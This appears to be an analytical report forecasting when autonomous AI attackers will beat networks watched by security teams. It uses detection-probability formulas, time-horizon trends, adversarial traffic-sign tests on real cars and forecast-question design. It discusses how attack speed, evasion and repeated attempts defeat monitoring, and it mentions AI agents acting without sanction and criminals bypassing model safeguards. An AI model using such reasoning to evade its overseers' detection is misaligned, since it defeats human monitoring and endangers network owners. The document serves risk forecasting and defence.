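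The most persistent case is in Denver, where Waymo began public service in September 2026. By late November, one man had blocked and egged its cars more than 30 times, according to Police1's *Man has trapped Waymos in cones and egged them 30+ times* (2026). He stops in front of a car and surrounds it with traffic cones, and the car stays there because it treats cones as marking a closed area. *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that the district attorney's office had not brought charges because it saw no damage. His car is registered to a company that supplies vehicles to drivers for Lyft, a Waymo competitor, which may or may not explain his motive.

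He is an adaptive opponent in a small way, because he found a behavior the cars share and exploited it repeatedly. The 30 incidents cost Waymo only about $2,000 in total. If each one held up a car for half an hour, together they took 15 car-hours, while a fleet of 4,000 cars has 96,000 car-hours available every day. Even an imitator in every city would make little difference to the company's averages.

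Pedestrians could do something similar without breaking the law. Adam Millard-Ball, an urban planning researcher, argued in 2016 that a street crossing is a game of chicken, in which pedestrians usually wait because a driver might not stop. If they know a car will always stop, they can walk out whenever they like. Suppose a pedestrian values the time saved by crossing immediately at *b* and the harm from being hit at *L*. Stepping out is worthwhile if the chance that the car fails to stop is below *b*/*L*. With *b* at 50 cents and *L* at $5 million, that threshold is one in ten million. Few people would trust a human driver to be that reliable, but they might eventually trust a robotaxi with a good enough reputation.

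The safer the cars become, the easier they are to exploit in this way. This would cause delays rather than injuries, so Waymo's 93% reduction in pedestrian injury crashes doesn't rule out pedestrians holding up its cars every day. There seems to be no published count of how often they do. Waymo has operated in San Francisco since 2022 and its service there is busy, which suggests that the problem is manageable so far, but most pedestrians may not yet have learned how the cars behave. Companies will probably also respond, for example with remote staff, cameras and prosecutions.

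### Altered traffic signs in the laboratory and on real cars

Researchers have studied a more technical opponent, who alters traffic signs so that a car's software misreads or misses them. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that altered signs could consistently fool one commercial car's sign recognition on real roads. Most later studies tested only academic recognition programs.

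In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), presented at a security conference in February 2025, Wang, Xie and colleagues tested published attacks on four popular car models from 2023 or 2024. (The first author is not the Wang of the KataGo study.) One model could recognise only stop signs, two only speed limit signs, and one both, which makes five pairs of car and sign. The researchers chose the three published methods for hiding a sign that had already worked, in physical tests, on programs other than the one used to design them. They designed each attack once with each of two openly available recognition programs, giving 30 combinations (5 × 3 × 2), and ran each combination three times.

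The cars drove at 5 miles per hour on the roof of a car park, in similar sunlight each time. An attack counted as a success if the car failed to display the sign when a driver would have needed it. Without an attack, the cars displayed the signs in every run.

| Method | Success against other programs in the original paper | Combinations that worked on the real cars |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
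| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |
| All three | 51.6% on average | 2 of 30 (6.7%) |

The average success rate was 45 percentage points lower than in the original papers. The method with the best laboratory result was the only one that never worked, so the earlier results didn't help to rank the methods either. Poor copies of the attacks probably don't explain the drop, because when the researchers repeated the original laboratory tests, their versions of RP2 and FTE did about as well as the published ones, and their version of SIB did better.

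Success again varied widely between targets. Both successful combinations involved the same car and its recognition of stop signs, and both worked in all three runs. For that car and sign, a third of the combinations worked (2 of 6), while none of the 24 combinations for the other four pairs did. Applying the 6.7% average to every car would therefore overestimate the success rate for most of them and greatly underestimate it for one.

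The researchers think that memory explains part of the drop. Three of the four cars remembered a sign until they had driven past it, even when the researchers showed it for one second and then hid it for a minute. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work at every moment when the car could recognise the sign. If there are ten such moments and the attack has an independent 90% chance at each, it succeeds 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). Memory makes faking a sign easier, because the attack has to fool the car only once. With an independent 20% chance at each of ten moments, a fake would succeed 89% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

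But memory doesn't explain which cars resisted, because the only car without it was never fooled and the car that was fooled had it. Other differences between the products must matter too, and outsiders can't easily examine them.

The study measures how well old attacks carry over to new targets, since none of the attackers had practised against the cars. Game agents that resisted familiar attackers often lost to new ones that had trained against them, so 6.7% is closer to a lower bound on the cars' vulnerability than to an estimate of it. The cars were ordinary models that display road signs to a human driver. The study did not test robotaxis, whose other sensors and detailed maps should make a missed stop sign less dangerous.

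### When driving is a fair comparison

The developers spent most of the 13 years reducing failures to a very low level across a huge variety of situations, nearly all of which would have existed even if everybody on the street had been friendly. A forecast therefore should not treat the 13 years as the time AI needs to overcome an adversary. To isolate the effect of hostility, researchers would have to compare the same cars in similar cities with different amounts of it, and count blocked and abandoned trips as well as crashes.

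An AI system that attacks computer networks does not need to be as reliable as a driverless taxi. Taking over a network in 3 of 10 attempts was big news in April 2026, but a taxi that completed only 3 of 10 trips would not be put into service. An attacker can also copy its software immediately and doesn't need a regulator's permission. These differences suggest a much shorter lag between success in tests and success in the real world than in driving.

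Driving is a better guide to how soon organisations will let AI do work in which a single mistake can do serious damage. Like Waymo, companies deciding whether to let an AI defender disconnect machines without asking anyone need evidence about rare failures, and they can collect most of it only after they start using the system.

Few people attacked the robotaxis, and those who did mostly used cones, eggs, stones or fire. As far as we know, none of them spent months practising against a copy of the software, as the researchers did with KataGo. The robotaxis' success therefore doesn't show that adversaries hardly matter.

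## Turning a test result into a probability and a date

The lags in the past cases range from one month to more than ten years, too wide a spread to serve as a forecast. To narrow it, a forecaster can start from a particular test result and correct it for detection, the target's extra difficulty and improvements in the defences. The forecaster can also use results from earlier models to estimate how success in easy settings relates to success in hard ones. All these methods rest on assumptions that often fail, so it is worth using several and comparing how much their answers differ.

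### Success under detection

Suppose an attack takes *m* steps and the defender has a probability *q* of catching the attacker at each step. If the steps are independent and one catch ends the attack, an attacker with an undefended success rate of *p* succeeds with probability

*p* × (1 − *q*)ᵐ.

AISI's range The Last Ones has 32 steps, and the later version of Mythos Preview completed it in 60% of attempts. A defender who rarely notices any single step would still stop most attacks of that length:

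| Chance of a catch per step | Attacks that escape detection | Success if the undefended rate is 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 72% | 43% |
| 2% | 52% | 31% |
| 5% | 19% | 12% |
| 10% | 3% | 2% |

A paired comparison lets us use the formula to calculate the catch rate per step from the test results. If a model takes over an undefended network in 60% of attempts and a defended copy in 15%, the defender stops three quarters of the attacks that would have succeeded. Over 32 steps, a catch rate of only 4.2% per step is enough to do this (1 − 0.25^(1/32)).

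A catch rate per hour may be more natural for a security team than one per step. Suppose a team has a 10% chance of stopping an intruder each hour. An attack that takes 42.6 hours, GPT-6 Astra's median on Zero Energy, would escape 1% of the time. An attack that takes 15.4 hours, GPT-6.2 Astra's median, would escape 20% of the time, and one that takes 5.3 hours, that model's fastest run, would escape 57% of the time. Speed can help an attacker as much as stealth. But the models had no reason to hide in these runs, and a model that tried to avoid alarms would probably work more slowly.

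### Why the steps are not independent

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Ord similarly assumed that an agent is equally likely to have an ordinary failure in every minute of a task, with task length measured by the time a person would need. Under this assumption, the agent's success rate halves each time the task gets longer by a fixed amount. That amount is the agent's 50% time horizon, and its 80% horizon should be about a third as long.

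The data do not quite fit a constant failure rate. METR, a non-profit that measures AI systems' time horizons, found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*). Success falls faster at first, and more slowly later, than it would at a constant rate. Ord concluded in 2026 that agents' failure rates decline as a task goes on.

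*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that the same curve can appear when every task has a constant failure rate but some tasks are harder than others. Detection works the same way. Suppose that nobody reads the alerts on half of all networks, and that on the other half the team catches 10% of steps. The average catch rate is 5%, for which the formula predicts that 19% of 32-step attacks escape. The true share is 52%, because every attack escapes on the unwatched networks and 3% escape on the watched ones. An attacker who has survived ten steps has a 74% chance of being on an unwatched network, so the chance of being caught at the next step has fallen from 5% to 2.6%, although no team has become less attentive.

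Running each attack twice on the same network would reveal such differences. If an attacker succeeds 20% of the time, both runs should succeed on 4% of networks if all networks are alike, and on 20% if the outcome depends entirely on the network. Runs clearly tend to agree on METR's software tasks. According to Zhao, all of a model's runs on a task had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent.

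Other kinds of dependence hurt the attacker. Alerts add up, so a team that ignored the first five may investigate the sixth. Steps can also become harder as an attack gets longer. In four experiments with two open reasoning models, Zhao doubled the number of steps requested, and each time the models did worse on the opening steps, which were the same in the short and long versions. The longer lists in the prompt accounted for the largest part of the drop. The tasks were artificial, but the results suggest that success rates from short exercises will overstate how well a model does in a long attack.

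Detecting an intruder may not end the attack. In one test by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, the defender noticed the intruder quickly but still lost 11 of 13 machines, as many as when nobody was defending. It is therefore safer to define *q* as the chance of stopping the attack and to estimate it separately for different kinds of defending team. It is also safer to average the resulting attack success rates than to average the values of *q*.

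### How many targets offset a low success rate

An attacker with a 3% chance against each network has a 95% chance of at least one success in 100 independent tries:

1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95.

If an AI system has a 3% chance of taking over any given well-defended network, 23 independent tries give it an even chance of taking over at least one. With many more tries, the probability that it takes over some well-defended network can be close to one, even though the probability for a particular network is still 3%.

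Differences between networks don't affect the calculation, as long as the attacker tries a new, randomly chosen network each time. The calculation is wrong when the same factor decides the outcome across networks. Suppose most of them use the same protective software, and there is a 10% chance that the model can get past it. If it can, it succeeds against 30% of networks; otherwise, it never succeeds. The average success rate is still 3%, but the chance of at least one success in 100 tries is only 10%. Attempts also stop being independent when security teams warn each other after the first attack.

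### The lag from a difference in difficulty

If a target is *k* times as hard as the test, meaning that it requires a time horizon *k* times as long, and the time horizon doubles every *d* months, then

lag = *d* × log₂ *k*.

With AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months, a target eight times as hard would take three doublings, or 14.1 months. METR's latest estimate of the doubling time is 3.6 months for a set of mostly software tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). That would reduce the lag to 10.8 months.

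The formula also converts a known lag into an implied difficulty, *k* = 2^(lag/*d*). The table applies it to the eight months between AISI's two announcements and to the 4.9 months between the announcements of Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra.

| Doubling time | Implied *k*, 8 months | Implied *k*, 4.9 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months (METR, software) | 4.7 | 2.6 |
| 4.7 months (AISI, cyber, February 2026) | 3.3 | 2.1 |
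| 8 months (AISI, cyber, November 2025) | 2.0 | 1.5 |

The formula only restates the interval in other units, so none of these values is a measured difficulty. It would give the same *k* for any two tests eight months apart. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had also moved ahead of the 4.7-month trend by the spring. If progress was faster than the trend, the true *k* for a given interval is higher.

The doubling time is fairly stable. AISI estimated it at 4.7 months, and leaving out any one model moved the estimate to between 4.1 and 5.0. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's earlier software results. The length of the horizon at any given time is less certain, because tasks that take people equally long vary widely in how hard they are for models, and a batch of tasks that happens to be easy raises every model's horizon at once. Kwa and colleagues therefore trust the slope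 of their trend more than any single model's horizon.

In long extrapolations, an error in the slope matters more than an error in the starting point. Kwa and colleagues calculated in 2025 that a horizon of one month of work was about eight doublings, or 4.8 years, away. A doubling time twice as long would add another 4.8 years, while halving the current horizon would add only 0.6. Forecasts about defended targets often involve just one to three doublings, so an error in the target's estimated difficulty can matter as much as an error in the slope. If a target is twice as hard as the test (*k* = 2), assuming *k* = 4 doubles the predicted lag, just as a doubling time twice as long would.

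The formula also assumes that each doubling of human time adds the same difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without that assumption. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, then rose steadily. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

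### When the defences improve too

A company's network does not stay as it is while attackers improve. Let *G* be the current gap in doublings, *a* the number of doublings the attacker gains per month and *b* the number by which the target becomes harder. Then

lag = *G* / (*a* − *b*).

Take a gap of two doublings and an attacker who gains one every 4.7 months:

| Defender's rate compared with the attacker's | Lag |
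|---|---|
| Fixed target | 9.4 months |
| Half as fast | 18.8 months |
| 80% as fast | 47 months |
| 90% as fast | 94 months |
| Equally fast | The gap never closes |

When the two rates are close, a small error in either moves the predicted date by years, so a forecaster can say that success won't come soon but not when it will.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues expect attackers and defenders to improve at the same rate, but that would preserve any existing gap between them, including one that favours the attacker. The attacker won every defended run on their enterprise network, so it would keep winning there if both sides improved equally.

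One of their own results also suggests that progress can affect attack and defence differently. The small model alias2-mini captured no flags when attacking the MHBench networks, but it defended them as well as the much stronger Opus 4.6 did. If even a weak model can do most of the useful hardening, better models may improve defence of such networks only a little while improving attack a lot.

The formula fails when defences improve in jumps. Suppose a company replaces its security system every 18.8 months, and each replacement makes the network four times as hard to attack. Its defences then improve at half the attacker's rate on average, so the formula gives 18.8 months for an attacker who is two doublings behind to catch up. But an attacker who is that far behind just after a replacement catches up in 9.4 months, and then has another 9.4 months before the next one. Patching can instead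 delay the attacker, because if the attack depends on a single flaw, one update can put an attacker who was about to succeed back at the start.

### Curves and lines fitted to earlier results

Item response models come from educational testing. They give every test-taker an ability and every question a difficulty, both estimated from the answers, and predict success from the difference:

log-odds of success = slope × (ability − difficulty).

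The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. METR's version replaces estimated difficulty with the logarithm of the time *t* that people needed. For an agent with a 50% horizon of *h*, the odds are (*h*/*t*)^*β*, where *β* describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon, *β* is about 0.86. With that *β*, an agent with a 50% horizon of 20 hours would succeed at 80% of 4-hour tasks and 20% of 100-hour tasks.

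Converting a gap in success rates into a time lag requires both this curve and a doubling time. Suppose a model takes over an undefended network in half of its attempts and a guarded copy in 10%, so the defender divides the model's odds of success by nine. On METR's curve, the model would need a time horizon about 13 times as long to take over the guarded copy half the time. That is 3.7 doublings, or 17 months at AISI's rate. If the defender also divides a stronger model's odds by nine, a model that succeeds in 90% of attempts on the undefended network should succeed in half of its attempts on the guarded copy.

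AISI's results show how far off such a conversion can be. Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 30% of attempts in April, and GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on Zero Energy is probably at least 74%. Going from 30% to 74% on the curve takes a horizon nine times as long, which would take 15 months on trend even if Zero Energy were no harder than The Last Ones. Zero Energy is harder, and the increase took only eight months. Progress was probably faster than the trend, but the curve is also too shallow for this use because it averages over many tasks of varying difficulty. On a single network, a modest improvement can take a model from never succeeding to always succeeding.

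A forecaster can plot earlier models' success in the hard setting against their success in the easy one, instead of assuming a curve. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) did this in *Accuracy on the Line*, mainly for image recognition. They tested models on data like their training data and on data from changed conditions, including satellite images and wildlife photographs. The two accuracies were strongly correlated across models with different designs, training set sizes and training times.

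Suppose three models succeed at 60%, 70% and 80% of undefended tasks and at 20%, 35% and 50% of defended ones. These points lie on a straight line, which predicts that a new model that succeeds at 90% of undefended tasks will succeed at 65% of defended ones. This method needs results from several models under both conditions, but no theory of defence. *CyberPersistBench* has such data because it ran several agents with security controls off and on.

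Some changes weaken the relationship. Miller and colleagues found lower correlations for certain artificially distorted pictures and for classifying tissue samples. The line is also useless once models reach the top of the easy test, as both Astra models did on Zero Energy.

The line fails against adaptive opponents for a more basic reason. Every model in the image study faced the same changed pictures, but an opponent who studies an agent picks the conditions that agent handles worst. In the Street Fighter tests, trained attackers beat a highly rated agent almost as often as a much weaker one, so a line through those two points is almost flat. A line fitted to other models may still hold for a security team that treats all intruders alike, because every model then faces the same conditions, as in the image study. If the team has practised against the model being forecast, the forecaster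 needs results from tests with that team.

### Tidy tasks and messy ones

Most of METR's tasks in 2025 lacked the features that make a defended network hard to attack. None involved other autonomous agents, very few penalized a single mistake heavily, and the environment typically didn't change unless the model changed it. Kwa and colleagues therefore scored their longer tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, such as limited resources, novelty and the need to coordinate in real time. The average task scored 3.2 out of 16, and none scored above 8.

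Each additional point was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower than the task's length predicted. Near a 50% success rate on METR's curve, a drop of that size corresponds to half a doubling in task length, or two and a half months of progress at AISI's rate. If a security team raised an otherwise identical network's score by four points, AI would reach the same success rate around ten months later than it would without the team.

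This estimate is shaky because messiness explained only a quarter of the variation left after accounting for task length, and the researchers had picked factors they expected to trouble the models of the time. A task with several messy features also differs from one with an opponent.

The finding about trends is more useful. Between January 2023 and May 2025, the success rate on tasks of under an hour rose by 40 percentage points for both the messier and the tidier half of those tasks. Messiness seemed to delay success without slowing progress, as the lag formula assumes.

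Later evidence is less reassuring. METR asked four maintainers of open-source projects to review 296 code changes written by AI. According to daily.dev's summary, the maintainers' acceptance rate would have been 24 percentage points lower than the automatic tests' pass rate, and they would have rejected about half of the changes that passed. Weaker evidence suggested that quality, as judged by maintainers, was also improving more slowly than test scores. If so, the gap between test and target grows over time, and a lag calculated from today's gap is too short.

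*METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that in METR's November 2026 update, models kept improving exponentially on tasks with checkable answers, but METR's staff did not find a single AI-designed evaluation useful. It is easy to check whether an attacker has taken control of a machine, but harder to check whether it has stayed unnoticed, because a good security team doesn't tell an intruder that it is watching. Training may therefore improve models' ability to break in faster than their ability to evade detection, which is consistent with Irregular's flat results for evasion.

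Which people are timed can matter as much as messiness. On real problems from METR's software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code, and the models' results matched the contractors' times. A factor of 5 to 18 is 2.3 to 4.2 doublings, or 11 to 20 months. Someone who times the test with outside experts and the target with its own administrators would get a badly wrong *k*.

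### Weighting the past cases

The record of earlier lags provides a check on these calculations. For a forecast about a network with a security team, we can give each case a weight of 1 and halve it for every "no" to four questions:

- Was the task an attack on computer systems?
- Did anybody seriously try to stop or beat the AI system?
- Was an occasional success enough?
- Did developers keep trying throughout the interval?

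Five of the cases are game agents playing people in the ordinary way. They share one weight, so that they don't outvote everything else.

| Case | Lag | Computer attack | Opposition | Occasional success enough | Kept trying | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones to Zero Energy | Under 8 months | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | 1/2 |
| XBOW, exercises to bug bounties | 10 months | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | 1/2 |
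| Mayhem, beating machines to beating people | Over 10 years, open | Yes | Yes | No | No | 1/4 |
| AlphaGo | 5 months | No | Yes | No | Yes | 1/20 |
| Dota 2 bot, one against one | 1 month | No | Yes | No | Yes | 1/20 |
| OpenAI Five, to the world champions | 10 months | No | Yes | No | Yes | 1/20 |
| AlphaStar, to the best players | Over 10 months, open | No | Yes | No | Yes | 1/20 |
| Generals.io agent | 9 months | No | Yes | No | Yes | 1/20 |
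| KataGo, strong play to resisting trained attackers | Over 6 years, open | No | Yes | No | Yes | 1/4 |
| Driverless cars, mock streets to public rides | 12.9 years | No | No | No | Yes | 1/8 |

The 2025 espionage campaign is missing because people steered the AI, so its success was of a different kind.

If we count AlphaStar's lag as longer than a year, cases with lags under a year make up 64% of the total weight. Most of that comes from the two cases without opposition. Among the cases with opposition, the share is 27%. Dividing by three instead of two for every "no" would raise the first share to 73% and leave the second at 27%, so the choice of cases matters more than the size of the penalty. Apart from AlphaStar's, every lag is either under a year or at least six years, which is a reason not to quote an average.

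### A forecast for a network with a security team

The target is a network like Zero Energy, but fully patched, with every protection switched on and people watching it around the clock. The attacker is GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards, starting from a foothold and working without human help. What is the probability that a single attempt takes over the network?

The forecast starts with the success rate against an undefended network. The model succeeded in all 12 runs on Zero Energy, but that was a single network with some protections turned off and updates out of date. For a network with those weaknesses fixed, 70% seems reasonable, with a range of 50% to 90%.

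To account for the security team, we can combine its chance of stopping the attack each hour with the model's median time of 15.4 hours. The evidence for that hourly chance varies very widely. AISI's own staff took three days to notice its agents' unsanctioned activity, which corresponds to a rate of about 1.4% per hour, while an AI defender on the military network contained an attack within 48 minutes. We chose the weights in the table by judgement, since neither example involved people guarding a hardened network against a model this strong.

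| Team | Chance of stopping the attack per hour | Attack finishes first | Success rate | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 2% | 73% | 51% | 25% |
| Ordinary | 10% | 20% | 14% | 50% |
| Alert | 30% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 25% |

The weighted average, **20%**, is the forecast for one attempt on a randomly chosen network of this kind, with a range of **8% to 38%**. The low end assumes an undefended rate of 50% and a mix of 50% alert, 40% ordinary and 10% slow teams. The high end assumes an undefended rate of 90% and a mix of 25% alert, 25% ordinary and 50% slow teams. If the team is known, its own row gives a better forecast.

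The 20% chance of takeover assumes that the attacker already has a foothold. If it has to break in from outside and has a 40% chance of getting a foothold, the chance of takeover falls to 8%. If the attacker starts with a foothold in each of ten such networks, the chance that it takes over at least one is 89% if the outcomes are independent. That chance is 67% if the 70% is the probability that the model can cope with full protection at all, because the answer would be the same for all ten networks.

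We can estimate the date when an AI system will succeed against the ordinary team in half of its attempts. On METR's curve, raising the success rate from 14% to 50% takes 3.1 doublings. The second and third rows below show the results, counting from AISI's test in November 2026 with doubling times of 3.6 and 4.7 months.

In the first row, the improvement comes from speed instead. If the undefended rate stays at 70%, the attack has to finish in 3.2 hours, almost five times as fast as now. GPT-6.2 Astra was 2.8 times as fast as GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI published the newer model's system card two and a half months after unveiling the older model. At that pace, the required speed is about four months away, though one pair of models is weak evidence of a trend.

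| Assumption | Date | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Speed keeps improving as it did between the Astra models | March 2027 | 20% |
| Longer time horizons, fixed defences | October 2027 to January 2028 | 30% |
| Longer time horizons, defences improve half as fast | September 2028 to April 2029 | 30% |
| Defences keep pace | Never | 20% |

These weights, again a judgement, give a 50% chance by the end of January 2028 and 80% by the end of April 2029. January 2028 is almost 22 months after the first takeover of an undefended range. Based on the past cases, the chance of success within that time is 27% or 64%, depending on whether we include cases without opposition. A reasonable forecast from both approaches is **45% by the end of January 2028, with a range of 30% to 60%**. For attackers who depend on models they can download, every date should be four to seven months later, which is the lag AISI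 measured between open-weight models and the frontier.

Most of the uncertainty in both forecasts comes from the defenders. Lowering the ordinary team's rate from 10% to 5% per hour would more than double the attacker's chance against it, from 14% to 32%, while no plausible change in the undefended rate could do that.

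## Writing, updating and scoring the forecast

A forecast of 45% by the end of January 2028 is only useful if people can later agree on whether the event happened. They couldn't agree if the question were "When will AI hack hardened systems?", because OpenAI's and Irregular's results for the same model would already give opposite answers, and AISI counts a network as hardened even if nobody is watching it.

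### Terms to fix in advance

The table gives one possible set of terms for a question about networks with a security team. The question uses ten networks because repeated attempts on one network reveal little about others.

| Term | Wording |
|---|---|
| Target | Ten company networks, or realistic copies, each with a restricted section and no planted route into it |
| Patch level | Every security update more than 14 days old installed, all protective software on |
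| Staffing | Analysts on duty day and night, free to lock accounts and disconnect machines, and not told when an attempt will start |
| Starting access | An ordinary employee's account on one machine |
| Attempts | One per network, with all ten results published |
| Compute budget | $1,000 and 72 hours per attempt |
| Human help | None after the first instruction |
| Model safeguards | Off |
| Success | Administrative control of the restricted section |
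| Who decides | AISI, or a panel named in advance if AISI runs no such test |

GPT-6 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 42.6 hours and cost $429, so these limits leave some room for a harder network. A dollar limit buys more computation as prices fall. A token limit is better for questions about capability at a fixed amount of computation, though companies count tokens differently.

The terms should also cover attempts that break down for technical reasons, like GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, and the possibility that nobody runs the test. If there is a 60% chance of a test and a 45% chance of success given a test, the chance of a published success is 27%. If no test takes place, someone interested in capability should cancel the question, while someone interested in what the public will know should resolve it as "no".

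### Three questions instead of one

With these terms, the vague question becomes three:

1. **First success:** By 31 January 2028, will an AI system take over at least one of the ten networks?
2. **Reliable success:** By the same date, will a single AI system take over at least five of the ten?
3. **Reliable success after defenders adapt:** If a system passes the second test, will it take over at least five networks again after the security teams have spent 90 days running it against copies of their networks and changing their defences?

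The two questions could resolve "yes" years apart. At the earlier estimate of 14% per attempt against an ordinary security team, GPT-6.2 Astra would have a 78% chance of taking over at least one of ten networks if the outcomes were independent, and just over 60% if the main uncertainty is whether the model can cope with full protection at all. The first question could therefore resolve "yes" as soon as somebody runs the test. The 45% forecast is for the second question.

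The question should also state what success rate counts as "reliable". On METR's curve, requiring eight successes out of ten instead of five would add 2.3 doublings of the time horizon, or about 11 months at AISI's rate. With only ten attempts, a system with a true success rate of 30% would succeed at least five times by luck 15% of the time. If companies tested six such systems, at least one would pass with a probability of 62%, so it would be sensible to require a second series of attempts before resolving the question.

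In the third question, the defenders move last, which could decide the result. KataGo, for example, won every test game against an old attacker until researchers retrained the attacker. If half the systems that pass the second test also pass the third, the chance of passing both is about 22% (0.45 × 0.5).

### Updating on new evidence

Bayes' rule gives the size of an update. The odds of the event after seeing the evidence equal the odds before seeing it, multiplied by the likelihood ratio. This ratio is the probability of the evidence if the event will happen, divided by the probability of the evidence if it won't.

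Suppose a forecaster gives reliable success a 30% probability, the low end of the earlier range. A new model then does far better than GPT-6 Astra on Irregular's evasion challenges. The forecaster thinks such a result has a 60% probability if reliable success is coming by January 2028 and a 30% probability if it isn't. The evidence is twice as likely in the first case, so the odds rise from 3:7 to 6:7:

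6 / (6 + 7) ≈ 46%.

If the next model does no better at evasion, the same assumptions require a downward update, to 20%:

(0.3 × 0.4) / (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.7) ≈ 0.20.

If a forecaster raises the probability after good results but doesn't lower it after disappointing ones, the forecast will drift too high. Counting the same evidence twice has a similar effect. AISI's blog post, its technical report and the news articles about Zero Energy all describe one set of runs. Counting two of these accounts as separate results, each with a ratio of 2, would raise the forecast from 30% to 63%.

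The table ranks possible evidence about reliable success. The ratios are rough judgements.

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | 30% becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Another takeover of an undefended range | 1.1 | 32% |
| A break-in at a real organisation whose defences are unknown | 1.3 | 36% |
| A takeover of a repaired, fully patched range that nobody is watching | 1.5 | 39% |
| A large improvement in evasion | 2 | 46% |
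| Several takeovers of ranges defended by experienced people | 4 | 63% |
| A documented takeover of a real, fully patched network while its security team was watching | 8 | 77% |

Another success against an undefended target would barely change the forecast, because the best models would now succeed there whether or not they could beat a security team. The ratio of 8 assumes that investigators can find out how many similar networks the attacker tried and how much people helped. One success in a hundred tries would be strong evidence for the first question but weak evidence for the second. If a strong model failed in every attempt against an experienced team, a ratio of 1/4 would reduce the forecast to 10%.

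### Brier scores

The Brier score measures the error of a probability forecast. It is (*f* − *o*)², where *f* is the forecast and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

The RAND Forecasting Initiative, a public forecasting platform, asked whether an AI-enabled cyberattack attributed to a state would significantly disrupt critical infrastructure in a G20 country before July 2026. According to the platform's *Forecasted Questions* page, the crowd's forecast was 15% early in 2026 and 4% at the end, and no such attack happened. Scored by squared error, the earlier forecast gets 0.0225 (0.15²) and the later one 0.0016 (0.04²). If the attack had happened, they would have scored 0.7225 and 0.9216. Some platforms add the squared errors for "yes" and "no", which doubles all these figures.

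One result can't show which forecast was better. Even if 15% was exactly right, a forecast of 4% would get the better score 85% of the time. If the true probability is *p*, the expected score is

*p*(1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)².

The first part is unavoidable, and the second is smallest when forecasters report what they believe. With *p* at 15%, the expected scores are 0.1275 for a forecast of 15% and 0.1396 for 4%. The average difference would reach two standard errors after about 170 independent questions of this kind. Forecasts about defended networks will resolve far too slowly to supply that many, so forecasters should also predict smaller events, such as the next model's evasion score.

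### Public questions on AI and hacking

There seems to be no public forecasting question that requires an AI system to beat a network with active defenders. Existing questions are mostly about much larger harms or much easier feats.

The RAND question is of the first kind. It required AI involvement, attribution to a state and significant disruption, so a model could have stolen data from a well-guarded power company without affecting the answer. In *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country*, dschwarz and will_aldred (2023) asked forecasters on Metaculus whether people would widely attribute such a disaster to an AI cyberattack before 2025. The 84 forecasters gave it a 1% chance, and it did not happen. Their good score is no evidence of how well they would forecast a contest between a model and a security team.

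Another question shows how quickly forecasts can go out of date. In Metaculus' *When will an AI gain unauthorized access to systems* (2025), 14 forecasters gave a median date of July 2028 and a 25% chance of it happening by the end of January 2027. On an ordinary reading of the title, an OpenAI model did this in July 2026, two years before the median, when it broke into Hugging Face. The title doesn't require the system to be well defended.

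Question wording varies more on the prediction market Manifold. *Will an AI agent autonomously discover and report a novel security vulnerability* requires an official vulnerability number and a real deployed system, and excludes practice exercises. Traders put the chance at 90% by the end of 2026. The *Stephen Casper* question, also at 90%, asks whether a system comparable to Mythos will be widely available by the same date. It can be resolved by expert recognition, benchmarks or "industry consensus", which could lead to different resolutions. *What will be the best score on Cybench by December 31st 2025?* is much easier to settle because it has 40 fixed tasks and one named source for the result, but those tasks are capture-the-flag challenges. A question about defended networks should be as precise as the Cybench question and use a target like the one in the table of terms.

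### The NCSC's forecasts to 2027 and 2028

UK intelligence assessments use a standard probability scale, in which "unlikely" means 25% to 35%, "likely" means 55% to 75% and "highly likely" means 80% to 90%. Anyone can therefore score a forecast that uses these terms, if the event is clearly defined.

In May 2025, the NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* judged the development of fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks "unlikely to 2027", adding that skilled people would have to stay involved. Less than a year later, Mythos Preview took over a simulated network without human help, and the Astra models have since done so on a hardened one. If "development" means that the capability exists in a laboratory, the event has happened, and a forecast of 30% scores 0.49. If it means that real attackers use such a system, there is no clear public case yet, and the forecast would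 score 0.09 if none appears by the deadline, which could be the start or the end of 2027. Even a score of 0.49 wouldn't show that the NCSC was badly calibrated, because events given a 30% probability should happen three times in ten.

The same assessment included a more specific forecast that came true. The NCSC thought it highly likely that skilled criminals would try to get around the safeguards on AI models and AI-enabled penetration testing tools and offer the results as a service. In November 2026, it reported attacks that used agent software built for authorised testing, and illegal resale of access to commercial models. Nobody can properly score the NCSC's January 2024 judgement that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of attacks over two years, because that would require knowing how many attacks there would have been without AI.

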